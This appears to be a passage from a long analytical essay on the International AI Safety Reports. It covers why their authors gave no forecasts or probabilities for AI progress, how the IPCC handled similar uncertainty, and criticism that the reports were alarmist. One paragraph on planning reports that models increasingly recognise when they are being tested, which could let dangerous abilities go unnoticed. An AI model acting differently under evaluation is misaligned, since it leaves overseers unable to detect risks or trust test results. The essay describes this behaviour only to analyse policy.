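All three groups raised their estimates. The gap between experts and superforecasters halved, while both groups' estimates moved further from the public's. Experts also agreed somewhat more with one another, with 53% considering "technology of the century" the most likely level, up from 38%.

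But the Forecasting Research Institute found that 15% of participants raised their score by more than one point and 11% lowered theirs by more than one point. Most of the evidence therefore points to a shift in opinion, with only limited narrowing of disagreement. The question also concerns AI's impact, which depends on how people use AI as well as on how fast it improves. The institute gave no earlier figures for AGI that would show whether timelines had converged.

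Outside the panel, some forecasts are now much earlier. The AI Futures Project, which produced the *AI 2027* scenario, revised its timelines after METR's assessment of Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all predict that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows progress. They define this as AI so good at research that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than lose the AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given a 50% chance of this before 2029. The difference between 2027 and 2050 exaggerates the disagreement, because their milestone covers only AI research, while the panel's definition of AGI covers every office job. The panel also answered six months before METR published its assessment.

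Recent experience favours forecasters who expected fast progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most. AI experts had underestimated it less, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Todd had also underestimated it. These results are a good reason to raise short-range forecasts, but they are weaker evidence about events decades away.

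Better test scores may not bring the long-range forecasts closer together either. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people with shorter timelines tended to predict higher scores, including on FrontierMath. But it also points out that someone can expect the same scores as a person with a short timeline and still have a long one, because they think the tests are weak evidence of how close AI is to human level. Epoch AI describes this as a crucial difference between Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, who has argued that human-level AI is several decades away.

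## Why the authors endorsed no forecast, and the criticism that they said too little

The 2026 Report quotes other people's forecasts but endorses none of them. Its authors could have made their own forecast by naming a date when AI would reach a certain level of capability, giving each path a probability, or ranking the paths from most to least likely. They had strong reasons not to name a date, weaker reasons not to give probabilities, and the weakest reasons not to rank the paths.

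Across the three editions, the case for giving no timeline has six premises:

1. Researchers have no agreed method for predicting the pace of AI progress.
2. Nobody can say when breakthroughs or specific new abilities will arrive.
3. Higher test scores do not translate reliably into effects on the world.
4. The pace also depends on regulation, which the reports set aside.
5. A group of experts who disagree cannot honestly sign one number.
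6. Governments can manage without a number by planning for several cases.

### What the authors have said

Most of these premises appear as remarks on why AI is hard to forecast, and no edition presents them as a single argument. In the Interim Report, Bengio writes that "no agreed methodology exists to predict the pace" of progress. The summary says that a wide range of scenarios appears possible because there is no consensus on prediction. Computer Weekly quotes a passage from the 2026 Report that attributes the uncertainty partly to "unpredictable technical breakthroughs".

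Bengio and colleagues are most explicit about planning. The 2026 Report warns policymakers against underestimating abilities that emerge quickly and against overreacting to technical advances that may never have practical uses, and it concludes that planning for several scenarios is "essential". In an interview when the report came out, Bengio likewise advised governments and businesses to prepare for all the plausible scenarios.

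It is fair to infer that the contributors left out a forecast because they could not agree on one, though no edition says so. The Interim Report states that its contributors "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major", and in the foreword Bengio promises to treat such disagreement with "intellectual honesty". Carrier Management (2025), reporting on the 2025 Report, lists when AI will surpass human abilities among the biggest disagreements in the field. According to Newsday, Bengio said that the experts also disagreed about the scenarios and that "nobody has a crystal ball".

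The lead authors had opinions of their own. Less than four months before the 2026 Report came out, Bengio and colleagues publicly judged continued improvement more likely than a plateau. Bengio also distinguishes his views as a researcher from his role as Chair. When Transformer asked him whether anyone would solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, before AI became transformative, he answered as a researcher, "I really don't know." The 2026 Report probably doesn't rank the forecasts by likelihood because its authors were writing on behalf of a divided group, rather than because they thought ranking impossible.

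Ciarán Seoighe's printed objection to the Interim Report did not concern forecasting. In 2001, Stephen Schneider of Stanford University made the best-known case against leaving out probabilities. He was writing in climate science, about greenhouse gas emissions, so applying his arguments to the AI reports requires an inference.

### Is there any way to predict the pace?

Forecasters have several methods, each of which depends on a disputable assumption. Those who extend a trend assume that its causes will persist. Those who survey AI researchers assume that people who are good at building AI are also good at predicting it. Forecasters can also add up the growth in compute, data and algorithms, but nobody knows precisely how fast algorithms improve.

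The best estimate in the 2026 Report is that each year developers need about a third as much compute as the year before to reach the same performance. The data cannot rule out any rate between twofold and sixfold. Over four years, these rates lead to very different results:

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Gain after four years | Compute then needed to match a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today |
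|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 16-fold | 6 × 10²⁴ |
| 3-fold | 81-fold | 1 × 10²⁴ |
| 6-fold | about 1,300-fold | 8 × 10²² |

Bengio and colleagues write that progress at the upper bound could reduce the compute required by a factor of 10 to 100 by 2030. That range fits the twofold and threefold rates, but the sixfold rate would reduce the compute required far more.

The difference matters to a government that wants to monitor every training run above a certain size. If algorithms improve twofold a year, a developer will still need a very large training run in four years to match today's best models. If they improve sixfold a year, many smaller developers could match those models with training runs well below the threshold. In the 2025 Report, Bengio mentions that the rate of algorithmic progress has important implications for compute monitoring.

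A critic can accept all this and still want probabilities. Suppose three reasonable methods put the chance of a dramatic acceleration at 10%, 25% and 40%. The authors could report that estimates range from 10% to 40%, and officials would learn that acceleration is neither negligible nor the most likely outcome. Disagreement between methods is a better reason to give a wide range of probabilities than to give none.

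The authors could reply, correctly, that someone must decide which methods are reasonable enough to include, and that this decision would largely determine the range. But the 2026 Report already involves such decisions, since it quotes a small pilot survey on acceleration and extends one trend in software tasks.

### Breakthroughs and sudden abilities

The claim that nobody can predict when a breakthrough will happen is hard to dispute. In the 2025 Report, Bengio explains that breakthroughs are too rare for researchers to forecast by extending past trends. Specific abilities can also surprise researchers, even while overall performance improves smoothly. For example, large language models became able to add large numbers accurately once they reached a certain size and users told them to work step by step.

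Researchers disagree about how sudden such jumps are, and the answer depends partly on how they score models. Suppose a model has to write a ten-digit answer, and its chance of getting each digit right does not depend on the others. If its accuracy per digit rises from 70% to 90% and then to 99%, its chance of getting the whole answer right rises from 3% to 35% and then to 90%. The improvement looks sudden to a researcher who scores only whole answers, but one who scores each digit sees steadier progress and might have predicted the result. The Interim Report cites research along these lines and concludes that some abilities may be more predictable than they seem.

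Better measures would help forecasters, but the leap to fully correct answers can still matter in practice. Laboratory instructions for making a virus may be useless if they contain one serious mistake, but dangerous if they are fully correct. Governments therefore need to know when AI systems will get the whole answer right.

Not knowing the date of an event does not prevent anyone from estimating its probability. Insurers cannot say when a particular house will burn down, but they can still price a policy. If major breakthroughs arrive at random, once every *m* years on average, the chance of at least one within *t* years is:

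1 − e^(−*t*/*m*)

If breakthroughs come 20 years apart on average, the chance of one within five years is 22%. The chance is 39% if the average gap is 10 years and 12% if it is 40 years. This range is rough because AI researchers, unlike insurers with records of many fires, have few breakthroughs to count and may disagree about which ones qualify. Even so, it would exclude both the view that a breakthrough by 2030 is nearly certain and the view that it is hardly worth considering.

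### What would prove the range wrong?

The 2026 Report's range for AI progress by 2030 includes almost every outcome except AI getting worse. A critic could fairly object that a range this wide gives governments very little guidance about which outcome to expect.

Probabilities would let readers hold the authors to account. One common measure, the Brier score, compares the probability given to each outcome with what happened:

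score = Σ (*p* − *o*)²

Here *p* is the probability given to an outcome, and *o* is 1 if it happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and a range without probabilities cannot be scored. If the report had given slower progress 15%, continued progress 60% and acceleration 25%, its score would be about 0.25 if progress continued. If progress slowed, its score would be about 1.15, compared with 0.67 for giving each outcome a third.

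However, nobody could score even these probabilities unless the authors first defined the outcomes. They would have to choose a measure of progress and decide, for example, whether progress at 80% of the 2025 rate counted as "continuing" or "slowing". The 2026 Report doesn't set such boundaries, so percentages would have made its summary look more exact without making the claims much easier to check.

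The authors can also point out that "nobody knows" is sometimes the correct answer. The range is a useful reply to anyone certain that AI is about to stall or about to surpass people. Parts of the 2026 Report, such as the forecasts it quotes for mathematics scores, are easier to check than its summary. The charge of evasiveness is therefore fairer as a criticism of the summary than of the whole Report.

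### From test scores to effects

Bengio and colleagues say that even a perfect forecast of test scores would leave governments unsure what AI would do to jobs or crime. They give the example of a model that scores 90% on a programming test but may still be unable to build working software. In one study they cite, an AI agent wrote code that worked, but people had to put considerable effort into fixing its documentation, formatting and quality before a real project could use it.

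The time between invention and use also varies greatly. Software developers widely adopted AI coding assistants within one to four years of their release. Medical systems that match doctors' accuracy in research often need another three to five years for regulatory approval, training and integration into clinics. Someone who knew exactly when AI would reach a given level of diagnostic accuracy would still not know when patients would benefit. Experts disagree about whether such delays will shrink as organisations see their competitors gain from AI.

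This is a good reason not to treat a forecast of when AI will reach a test score as a forecast of when it will affect society, but forecasters can also predict social effects directly. The 2026 Report quotes an example, in which experts predicted that the use of self-driving vehicles would still be limited in 2030. The authors could have included more forecasts of this kind.

The delay is also shorter for some risks than for others. A hospital must wait for a regulator to approve a new diagnostic system, but a criminal can start using a new model to write better scam messages the day it comes out. Forecasts of what AI will be able to do are therefore more informative about misuse than about medicine or employment.

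### Leaving regulation out

In the Interim Report, Bengio writes that the pace of progress depends on technology and regulation, and that the report covers only the technology. The 2025 Report repeats the point. This limited what either edition could forecast, because governments might restrict large training runs or make it easier to build data centres and power stations.

A forecast could also turn out wrong because people believed it. If the authors had predicted that AI would be able to run large cyberattacks by 2028, and governments had responded by delaying the most capable models, the prediction would have failed. In the 2025 Report, Bengio worries that uncertainty can make people fatalistic, as if AI were something that "happens to us". He does not discuss the effect of dates, but an official date for human-level AI might have made readers even more fatalistic.

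Forecasters can largely deal with uncertainty about regulation by estimating what will happen if governments add no major restrictions. The AI Futures Project does this when it assumes that nobody deliberately slows progress. Such a forecast recommends no policy, so it would fit the reports' mandate. It would also help governments judge what their intervention might achieve. Of the six premises, the one about regulation is the weakest reason for leaving out probabilities.

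### Can a divided group sign one number?

A single number can badly misrepresent a group's views. Suppose 60 of 100 experts give AI a 2% chance of matching people on most cognitive tasks by 2030, and the other 40 give it 50%. The average is about 21%, which is close to nobody's estimate. The median is 2%, which doesn't reflect the views of the 40 experts who said 50%. Much of the group could reasonably refuse to sign a report in which the authors published either figure.

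But the authors could publish the two groups' views separately and state how large each group is. Without the sizes, a reader may assume that both sides have similar support, even if one is a small minority. That minority could be those who expect a plateau or those who expect a dramatic acceleration.

Counting how many contributors held each view would not be a good remedy. Governments nominated some of them, and Bengio appointed others for their expertise, so they are not a representative sample of any profession. If he had appointed ten more economists, the count might have changed even though the evidence had not. The number of people who hold a view is also a poor guide to whether it is true when many of them rely on the same few studies, or when their profession has a record of underestimating progress.

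A survey with a clear method for choosing its participants would be better. Bengio and colleagues were already working with the Forecasting Research Institute, and could have asked it to put the OECD's scenarios to its expert panel, with definitions precise enough to check in 2030. They could then have printed the spread of answers without anyone having to endorse the result. Instead, they report only that there is little consensus, so readers can't tell whether experts are evenly split or a large majority agrees and a few dissent.

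### How climate scientists handled the problem

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which inspired the AI reports, also summarises research for governments without recommending policies, but its authors attach agreed meanings to words about likelihood. The main terms are:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
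| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

IPCC authors also rate their confidence in a finding, from very low to very high, based on the quality of the evidence and how far it agrees. The IPCC's 2010 guidance asks them to be only as precise as the evidence allows, so they may give a full set of probabilities, a range, or just the direction of a change.

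The IPCC's treatment of climate sensitivity shows how a divided group can use these terms. Climate sensitivity is the eventual warming caused by a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air. In 2013 the IPCC could not agree on a best estimate because different lines of evidence pointed to different values, but it still judged that the figure was likely in the range 1.5–4.5 °C. In 2021, with better evidence, it narrowed the likely range to 2.5–4 °C and gave a best estimate of 3 °C.

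Readers can misinterpret the terms. In 2009 the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues found that people who read IPCC sentences tended to take "very likely" to mean much less than 90%. Printing the percentages beside the words reduces this problem but does not remove it.

### Schneider and the emissions scenarios

IPCC authors have been much more reluctant to give probabilities for human choices. In 2000 a team led by Nebojša Nakićenović published 40 scenarios of future greenhouse gas emissions for the IPCC and declined to call any of them more likely than the others. The scenarios also left out new climate policies, much as the early AI reports set regulation aside. Other scientists fed the scenarios into climate models, and in 2001 the IPCC projected warming of between 1.4 °C and 5.8 °C from 1990 to 2100.

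Schneider objected in *Nature* that governments could not judge a risk without knowing how likely it was. If the experts gave no probabilities, he argued, people who knew less would supply their own. For example, a reader who spread the probability evenly over the IPCC's range would infer a 20% chance of warming above 4.9 °C. That same year, the climate scientists Tom Wigley and Sarah Raper calculated a chance of only about 5%. They weighted the emissions scenarios equally but took into account that extreme warming required both high emissions and a sensitive climate.

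Nakićenović and his colleague Arnulf Grübler replied that emissions depend on social choices, and that scientists cannot calculate probabilities for these choices without repeated observations, which they don't have. They wanted researchers to explore every outcome instead of guessing which was most likely. Wigley and Raper's calculation does not answer this objection, because nobody had shown that the scenarios deserved equal weight.

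Later events gave each side some support. Many studies treated a scenario with very high emissions as "business as usual", which the climate researchers Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters criticised as misleading in 2020. The next year, IPCC authors noted that the likelihood of such high emissions was considered low. Readers had judged the scenario's likelihood for themselves, as Schneider feared. But the outlook for emissions had changed partly because renewable energy became cheap and governments adopted new policies, and a forecaster in 2001 could easily have missed both.

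### Where the comparison fails

Probabilities are harder to give for AI capabilities than for climate sensitivity. Climate scientists have a physical theory, a long record of measurements and an agreed quantity to predict. AI researchers have no equivalent of global temperature, scaling laws may not hold, and two good tests of AI can show different rates of progress.

Forecasters can check a prediction of next year's AI test scores after a year, whereas a climate scientist won't live to check a projection for 2100. Over several editions, the authors could learn whose probabilities deserve trust and publish each forecaster's track record. The chance to build that record is a strong reason to start giving short-range probabilities, even if the first ones are poor.

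Governments approve the summaries of the IPCC's main reports line by line, which gives the wording political authority but takes time. Bengio and his co-writers decide the text of the International AI Safety Report themselves. Carnegie Endowment (2024) warned that tying an independent report on AI too closely to a United Nations process could slow or compromise it. The IPCC's main reports usually appear five to eight years apart, and an AI assessment that took that long would describe obsolete systems.

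The IPCC's practice still suggests a compromise. The IPCC gives likelihoods for how the climate will respond to a given level of emissions, but mostly avoids giving them for the emissions themselves. The International AI Safety Report could similarly have estimated how likely capabilities are to keep improving at about the present rate if training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, while leaving open whether investors will pay for that growth. If the evidence didn't support even that estimate, the report could have rated its confidence in words.

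### Planning without probabilities

A range of outcomes with no probabilities attached can seem to support almost any policy. A minister could accurately quote the 2026 Report on a possible plateau to justify waiting, or on a possible dramatic acceleration to justify strict licensing. Governments also pass the range on to their own readers, as the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources did in *International AI safety report 2026* (2026).

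Planning for every case works best when one option is better in all of them. Suppose a government wants developers to add safeguards once AI can help amateurs make a dangerous virus. The safeguards would cost £40 million a year, and going without them once AI has this ability would cause an average of £200 million in harm a year. The government is choosing between two rules for 2027 to 2030. One makes safeguards compulsory from the start of 2029. The other requires tests costing £2 million a year and makes safeguards compulsory as soon as a model shows the ability.

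| Pace of progress | When the ability arrives | Cost with a fixed date | Cost with a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slows | After 2030 | £80 million | £8 million |
| Continues | Start of 2030 | £80 million | £48 million |
| Accelerates | Start of 2028 | £280 million | £128 million |

The test works better than the fixed date in every row, so the government can choose it without knowing how likely each row is. The fixed date would work slightly better only if it happened to fall very close to the day the ability arrived. In the 2025 Report, Bengio describes designing rules based on such tests as a key challenge for policymakers.

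This choice spares the government from having to predict the pace of progress, but it depends on how well the tests work. The 2026 Report warns that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, which could allow dangerous abilities to go unnoticed. If progress accelerated and the tests missed the ability altogether, the cost would rise to £608 million.

Other choices cannot avoid the question of likelihood. Suppose the same government is considering whether to replace the old control software in its power and water systems, at a cost of £600 million. The work takes three years, so waiting for clear evidence would mean finishing too late. If the old software stays, attacks by criminals using AI would cause the following losses:

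| Pace of progress | Cost of replacing the software | Cost of keeping it |
|---|---|---|
| Slows | £600 million | £0 |
| Continues | £600 million | £500 million |
| Accelerates | £600 million | £3,000 million |

If slower progress has a 40% chance and acceleration has a chance *a*, the average cost of keeping the old software, in millions of pounds, is:

500 × (0.6 − *a*) + 3,000 × *a* = 300 + 2,500*a*

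This exceeds £600 million when *a* is above 12%. A minister who thinks acceleration has an 8% chance should keep the old software, and one who thinks it has a 20% chance should replace it. The 2026 Report quotes a pilot survey in which superforecasters gave the first estimate and experts the second, although the survey defined acceleration differently. The minister's decision depends on which estimate they accept, but the Report's summary does not mention the disagreement.

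Decision theorists have proposed rules for choosing without probabilities. One is to pick the option with the least bad worst case. Here that means replacing the software, which limits the worst-case cost to £600 million instead of £3,000 million. But officials following this rule would replace the software even if acceleration had only one chance in a million. Robert Lempert and colleagues at the research organisation RAND take a more flexible approach, in which planners test each option against many possible futures and then look for ways to fix its weaknesses. The government might replace the software at its largest power stations first and prepare contracts for the rest. This would make a wrong guess less costly, but officials would still have to decide how much such preparation was worth.

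In the Interim Report, Bengio leaves it to policymakers to decide how much caution to show when risks are uncertain. How much risk a society should accept is a political question that scientists have no special authority to answer. But most ministers know less than the people who wrote the reports about the factual question of how likely AI is to accelerate.

Planning without probabilities also makes the choice of scenarios very important. If the authors had judged acceleration too unlikely to include, keeping the old software would have cost at most £500 million, and a government following the worst-case rule would have kept it. When the authors called acceleration plausible, they were already judging its likelihood, and that judgement could decide how the government spent £600 million.

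## The criticism that the framing was alarmist

Some readers wanted the reports to include more about what was likely, while others thought the reports made the future sound too dangerous. A member of the Expert Advisory Panel was the first to put the second complaint on record.

### Seoighe's objection

Ciarán Seoighe was Ireland's panel member for the first two editions. According to Silicon Republic's *'The stakes are high'* (2025), he was deputy chief executive of Research Ireland, a state research funder, when the 2025 Report came out, and he described himself as a conduit for Ireland's AI experts. Other Irish experts may therefore have shared his concerns, although the Interim Report lists the objections under his name alone.

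In the first of two notes in the Interim Report, Seoighe called the general tone "excessively negative". He accepted that the text described the future as open, but feared that its language could make humanity's outlook seem bleak whatever anyone did, and that this would weaken the report's effect on policymakers. He didn't explain how, but policymakers who think nothing will help have little reason to act, and they may stop reading if they find the gloom exaggerated.

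Seoighe objected to the tone of the whole report, and neither of his notes mentions the pace of AI progress. In his second note he asked for wider coverage of risks in future editions, including the effects of generative AI on education, democracy and the spread of information, and he called the lack of material on human rights assessments a significant omission. He also wanted the report to describe regulatory remedies alongside technical ones, which might have made it less bleak by showing readers what governments could do about the dangers.

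### How a range of speeds can alarm readers

Critics can argue more specifically that the International AI Safety Report may give an improbable case official standing by listing extremely rapid progress without saying how likely it is. Suppose a town council says that the river could stay within its banks, flood a footpath or destroy the high street. Residents can't tell whether the worst case happens once in ten years or once in ten thousand, and many will assume that the council mentioned it because it was worth worrying about.

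The reports' focus on risk adds to the problem by making faster progress look like more danger with little benefit. If AI progress tripled in speed, researchers might develop new medicines sooner, and criminals might find new ways to break into computer networks. A report about risks covers the break-ins in detail and largely leaves out the medicines.

The conclusion of the Interim Report gives this argument some support. Bengio writes there that, because AI's impact will probably be profound and progress "might continue to be rapid", the precautionary principle implies an urgent need to build consensus and spend resources on the risks. This principle holds that uncertainty is no excuse for delaying protection against serious harm. Bengio bases his call for urgency partly on the possibility of rapid progress, and draws no matching conclusion from the possibility of a slowdown. But he asks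 for modest steps, and research and discussion could be worth funding even if rapid progress were fairly unlikely.

### Critics inside and outside the project

Two of the best-known sceptics of dramatic claims about AI helped produce the reports. Arvind Narayanan was a senior adviser to all three editions, and Sayash Kapoor was a writer for the two full ones. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that AI will take decades to transform the economy and society. They distinguish between inventing a method, building an application and getting people to adopt it, which happen at different speeds. They also think the usual conception of "superintelligence" is incoherent.

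On this view, a reader who goes straight from "extremely rapid progress" to social upheaval skips two slow steps. The early editions encourage that mistake by discussing fast progress and severe risks close together. Yet Kapoor publicly defended the 2025 Report. Ali (2025), in *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety*, quotes his complaint that the wider debate had shifted from evidence to "speculation and existential risks". Kapoor thought the report provided the evidence this debate needed, and that "even laying out where experts disagree is quite helpful".

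Other contributors had doubts about the direction of AI but did not publicly call the report alarmist. Gaël Varoquaux, a senior adviser to all three editions, presented the report's main messages in *AI: from tech to public policy* (2025) alongside his paper criticising the belief that bigger AI models are better. Chinasa Okolo, a writer for the first two editions, neutrally described the range of possible speeds of AI progress in *Examining the capabilities and risks of advanced AI systems* (2024). She mainly asked for more participation by governments, researchers and civil society from poorer countries.

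*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), an academic response to the 2025 Report, objects to treating safety mainly as a technical property of AI systems, which is a different complaint from alarmism. Yann LeCun comes closer to that charge, since he has dismissed warnings that AI threatens human existence as "complete B.S." But he was criticizing those warnings, which Bengio has made in his own name, and not the range of speeds at which the reports said AI might progress.

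Companies could object privately when they reviewed drafts. Stephen Casper, who led the 2026 Report's section on technical safeguards, recalled in The AI Policy Podcast's *Inside The Second International AI Safety Report* (2026) that a prominent AI organisation had objected to a paragraph this way but failed to get it changed. He did not name the organisation or say whether it had found the paragraph alarmist.

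*AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, disputes their claim that advanced AI will spread slowly and opposes setting some risks aside because they are "speculative". This disagreement affects whether the International AI Safety Report should be considered alarmist. The report gave fast scenarios too much space if speculative risks deserve little attention, but if a risk can be both speculative and serious, leaving those scenarios out would have been a greater failure than frightening some readers.

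### Why the United States did not back the 2026 Report

Saif Khan of the US Department of Commerce was the panel's American member for the first two editions. When the 2026 Report came out, Bengio confirmed that the United States had commented on earlier drafts but declined to sign the final version. The department did not respond to a journalist's request for comment, and the government gave no public reason at the time. The decision was largely symbolic because panel members provide only technical feedback.

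The Trump administration had been hostile to talk of AI safety for at least a year. The German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?* quotes Vice President JD Vance telling leaders in Paris in February 2025 that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. A month later, the National Institute of Standards and Technology told partner scientists to remove "AI safety" from the skills it expected of members.

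Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, made a similar case in Delhi in February 2026. He complained in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (Kratsios, 2026) that too many international forums, including the United Nations' Global Dialogue on AI Governance, kept up "a general atmosphere of fear". He compared AI to nuclear power, which he thought fear had held back for decades. He also said that focusing policy on "speculative risks" protected established companies from competition and kept developing countries out of the AI economy. He did not mention the 2026 Report.

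The decision could also have been part of a general retreat from international agreements. The United States had left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization in January. But weeks after declining to sign the Report, it signed the summit's Delhi Declaration, according to Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026). It had refused to join the Paris summit's statement a year earlier. The Delhi Declaration refers to voluntary, non-binding cooperation and focuses on spreading the benefits of AI.

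A dislike of binding rules can't explain the difference, because the Report isn't binding either and recommends no policy. Its focus on risk may have mattered more, which would fit what Vance and Kratsios had said. But this evidence is circumstantial, and none of it concerns the range of speeds. An administration that wanted "AI safety" removed from a list of skills might have refused to sign a document called the International AI Safety Report whatever it said about pace.

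### How good are the replies?

Every edition includes slow progress as a possibility, and the 2026 Report adds a plateau. The highlights of the Interim Report begin with the experts who considered a slowdown "by far most likely". This is the simplest reply to the charge that the reports were alarmist and presented only fast progress, but it doesn't help a reader who gives all the listed speeds equal weight.

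Including probabilities would have answered that objection, and critics who found the reports evasive also wanted them. But the numbers might not have reassured readers. In the pilot survey quoted in the 2026 Report, the median expert gave a 20% chance of a threefold acceleration. A reader who had assumed a chance of one in a thousand would have been more worried after seeing that figure.

Defenders can also quote Bengio's statement in the Interim Report that "nothing about the future of AI is inevitable", but Seoighe acknowledged this point in his note and still found the tone too bleak. A stronger answer is that later editions devote more space to what people can do. The chapter on managing risks takes up about 22% of the main text in the Interim Report, 30% in the 2025 Report and 38% in the 2026 Report. The 2026 chapter covers institutions and society's resilience as well as technical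 safeguards, which is close to what Seoighe requested. But much of the added text concerns the limits of existing safeguards, so the extra space does not necessarily make the report more hopeful.

The later editions also mention benefits, but this is not entirely new. The Interim Report's first highlight already describes greater wellbeing, prosperity and scientific discovery as possible results of well-governed AI. In the 2025 Report, Bengio adds that "most of the time, in most applications", AI helps people and organisations be more effective. The 2026 Report includes a short paragraph on current uses in healthcare, research and education. None of the editions sets out to assess the benefits fully. The 2026 Report also has a narrower scope and leaves human rights, which Seoighe had wanted covered, to other assessments.

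A report with a wider scope would not necessarily be calmer. In its July 2026 report, the United Nations panel that Bengio co-chairs covered AI's risks and also its opportunities, including uses in health, education and agriculture. But Xinhua quotes him as warning that science "currently cannot guarantee" that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. His co-chair, the journalist Maria Ressa, called the technology transformative but said humanity would miss the promised gains if it stayed on its present course. Bengio led both projects, so their similar warnings are not independent evidence that the danger is real.

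### Have events answered the critics?

Events since 2024 have mostly supported the decision to include fast progress as a possibility. Lead writer Stephen Clare said on The AI Policy Podcast that capabilities had kept advancing rapidly in 2025, contrary to a popular story that they had stalled. Over about a year, the length of coding tasks that AI agents could reliably complete rose from under 10 minutes to about half an hour. METR's results from November 2026 also show continued exponential improvement in some capabilities. The experts who thought a slowdown was by far the most likely outcome have so far been wrong about the near future.

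This does not refute Narayanan and Kapoor, whose timescale of decades applies to AI's effects on society. The evidence on adoption is mixed. According to the 2026 Report, at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems weekly, and AI had spread faster than the personal computer. Yet in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America, probably fewer than 10% of people used it. Even where use is common, asking a chatbot for advice is a much smaller change than reorganising a hospital around AI. Kratsios, who was far more enthusiastic about AI than the reports' authors, still called adoption "the critical bottleneck".

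Evidence that AI could help people cause serious harm has become stronger. Kapoor judges such claims by marginal risk, meaning the danger AI adds to what people can already do without it. When a 2023 exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology showed that a language model could help someone make a biological weapon, he pointed out that all the information involved was also on Wikipedia. That reply has become less convincing because, by the time of the 2026 Report, AI systems could match or beat experts on tests of troubleshooting virology experiments, which an encyclopaedia cannot do. Several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out through testing that the models would meaningfully help novices develop such weapons.

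The US government also began to treat some of these risks as concrete. *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the government asked Anthropic to restrict access to two models because of their cyber capabilities. It later asked OpenAI to limit the preview of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners while officials assessed what the model could do. These requests came after the decision on the 2026 Report, so they don't explain it, but they make it harder to dismiss every warning about advanced AI as speculation.

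Evidence of actual harm is more limited. Bengio and colleagues describe well-documented scams and fake intimate images, and real cyberattacks in which criminals and state-linked groups used AI. In an interview about the 2026 Report, Bengio told Transformer that "we can't be in total denial about those risks" now that empirical evidence is appearing. That is a fair reply to anyone who denies the risks altogether. But the worst outcomes named in the Interim Report include large-scale unemployment and humanity losing control of AI, and neither has happened.

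How much this absence proves depends on how likely someone thought a disaster was. Suppose that in May 2024 three experts put the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1%, 5% and 50%. The chance of getting through the next two and a half years without one would be:

| Yearly chance of catastrophe | Chance of none in two and a half years |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.8% |
| 5% | 88% |
| 50% | 18% |

The lack of a catastrophe is strong evidence against the third expert's view, but it barely helps to choose between the first two. A 5% yearly risk would still justify great concern, while a 0.1% risk would make much of the alarm look excessive.

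Precautions make the record harder to interpret. If a company blocks dangerous questions about viruses and no attack follows, a critic can say the threat was exaggerated and a defender can say the safeguard worked. To tell who is right, researchers would need to know how many would-be attackers the safeguard stopped, and how many of them could have succeeded only with the model's help.
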